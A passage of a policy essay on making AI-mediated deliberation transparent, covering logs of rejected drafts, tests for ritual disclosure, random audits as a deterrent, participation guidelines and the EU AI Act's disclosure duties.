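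A duty to keep records would remove that excuse. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a proposed city rule that would require companies to keep logs of covered customer-service chatbot conversations for three years. An equivalent rule for AI mediators would require the operator to store every draft, published or not.

### Why publication fails, and when it works

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered one explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). The substance of an organisation's work is hard to check, so auditors check whether the organisation has a system for checking itself, and organisations learn to produce the paperwork these audits need. New York's department came close to this when it missed possible problems with the auditors' independence and data that the Comptroller's staff noticed in the same set. With an AI mediator, the equivalent would be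 an inspector who confirms that the log has 64 entries for each table without reading any of them.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that someone who can see inside a system may still not understand it or have any power to change it. One of the ten limits of transparency they describe is that an organisation can hide important information by releasing too much. An operator that publishes 1,280 unsorted drafts on the morning of the vote would be doing this, perhaps unintentionally.

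Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should mostly stop relying on it. They say it works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, organisations present it well, and people read, understand and use it. They add that people already face more notices than they could ever read. Their argument is persuasive for individual participants, who have only a few minutes to spare. But most of their examples involve patients, borrowers and shoppers, who each have to read for themselves. A newspaper or campaign group can read a deliberation log for everyone else, so one competent reader may be enough.

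Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil conclude in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure rules change behaviour only if readers can use the information in a decision they were already going to make, and the organisation notices those decisions and responds. In 1998, for example, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, where diners see it while choosing where to eat. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that restaurants became cleaner and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

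The health result hasn't held up. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, probably because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across southern California. The design is still worth copying. The closest equivalent to a grade in the window is showing an assembly member a rejected draft beside the chosen one while she decides whether to endorse it.

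### A test for ritual disclosure

Ritual disclosure is publication that meets a requirement but gives nobody a usable way to check or object. Four questions can identify it:

1. Who reads it?
2. Which decision can it still affect?
3. How can the reader check it?
4. What can the reader do if something is wrong?

New York's law lost some of its effect because job seekers rarely found the audits, old audits disappeared, the city overlooked most of the potential problems, and complaints went to the wrong office. Failure on one of these points can undo success on the others, since a careful reader who has nobody to complain to is little better off than someone who never opened the file.

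| Disclosure | Who reads it | Decision it can still affect | Means of checking | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | Mostly researchers | Whether to apply, if the applicant finds it | Summary figures only | Complaint to the city; a request for another process, which the employer can usually refuse |
| UK algorithmic records | Nobody has shown | Usually how a department runs a tool it has already built | Depends on the details published | Whatever appeal the department offers |
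| Amsterdam and Helsinki registers | Nobody has shown | How the city runs a system it already uses | Plain-language description | Feedback to the city |
| Kyle's ChatGPT logs | Journalists and bloggers | Future use by ministers | The full text of the released exchanges | Public criticism |
| Two rejected drafts shown before an assembly votes | Every member | The endorsement | Comparison with her own opinion | Critique and vote |

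An operator has to answer the questions separately for participants and outside reviewers. Seeing two rejected drafts helps an assembly member but is of little use to a journalist, because the operator chose which two to show.

### Do unread records still deter misuse?

The main objection to this test is that a record can influence an operator even if nobody reads it, because the operator can't know in advance which records will attract attention. Reading logs is also getting easier, so someone could search a log that nobody reads today if a scandal breaks next year.

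There is some evidence that disclosure rules can change behaviour even when few people read what is disclosed. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Few residents ever looked at the figures, but reported releases fell by almost half by 2000. This example only partly supports the claim, because the factories estimated their own figures and knew that journalists and investors were reading them. In New York, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city to comply with the city's disclosure rules.

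But the New York employers who paid for audits and withheld them were presumably deterred only from publishing. Deterrence also depends on who might check. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken (2007) ran an experiment on more than 600 village road projects, which normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Telling villages that auditors would certainly visit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money made little difference on average.

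An assembly could borrow this idea by promising that outside reviewers will thoroughly examine a few tables, chosen by a public random number after the operator has finalized the log. Suppose the reviewers examine three of 20 tables. The chance that they examine at least one manipulated table is 60% if the operator manipulated five tables and 15% if the operator manipulated one. They could still miss the manipulation in a table they examine. If they noticed only one problem in 17, as New York's department did relative to the Comptroller's staff, the chance of detecting manipulation in the five-table case would be about 4%.

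The promise of review also has to come before the session, and reviewers need the participants' opinions and a working copy of the model. If these conditions are met, most of the log can safely go unread. Without them, an operator who manipulates a discussion table risks little more than if it had published nothing.

### What guidelines for participation ask for

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, issued good practice principles for deliberative processes in 2020 that could apply to an AI mediator. Organisers following them should publish the design of the process and all its materials in good time, and give participants the final say over the wording of their recommendations. The principles are strong on timing and the right to object, at least for participants. But they predate AI mediators, so an organiser could follow them without thinking of a system prompt or a rejected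 draft as material. The OECD's separate AI principles, updated in 2024, call for information that lets people harmed by a system challenge its output, but don't specify what that information is.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote its *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023) for organisations that consult people about the effects of an AI system. One of its three elements is visible impact, which means showing people what their contribution changed. A council that invited comments on a draft prompt could do this by publishing each objection with the council's response. This would make objecting worthwhile, but it wouldn't help an outsider check that the council used the prompt it published.

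People Powered, an international network that supports participatory democracy, rates digital participation platforms on criteria that include ethics and transparency. A council can consult these ratings while it can still choose another supplier. However, the ratings describe each platform in general, and the framing of a statement also depends on how each council sets up the platform.

AlgorithmWatch concentrates on checking, and recommends that officials use the swap test, which needs no special equipment. Participants could use the test too if the operator gave them access to the configured mediator. AlgorithmWatch has also called for public registers of automated systems in government, but these would have the same weaknesses as existing registers unless someone other than the agencies checked that they were complete.

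An operator could follow all of these recommendations and still generate 45 drafts without recording them. Preventing this would require both a rule that the operator save every draft and a reviewer with a reason to look for missing ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. The closest entry to a deliberation tool covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The list therefore probably doesn't cover an AI mediator in an ordinary consultation or citizens' assembly. A panel that writes a statement for voters before a referendum, as Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has done for ballot measures, comes closer to being covered, though its organisers would no doubt reply that they intend only to inform people. As in New York, the organisation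 that would bear the duties first judges whether they apply.

Even high-risk status wouldn't give the public a deliberation log. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and those who use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months, but the logs are for operators and regulators. These duties are not yet in force, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives December 2027 as the earliest date.

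The transparency duties in Article 50 are more relevant, and the two that matter most here have applied since August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Participants who type their opinions into an AI mediator would have to learn this by their first interaction. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. This duty would probably apply to a consultation report, and to an assembly's final statement if the operator publishes it.

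The second duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most councils would have an official read the summary before it went out, so they wouldn't need to label it. Such a review may change very little, judging by how rarely people rejected the Department for Transport's machine-made labels after seeing them.

Under Article 50, participants therefore learn about the AI before they contribute. They learn only that a model is involved, though, and the Article gives them no means of checking its work and no right to object to a draft. A council could comply by putting one sentence at the top of the screen, and the Act wouldn't require it to show anyone the system prompt or the rejected drafts.
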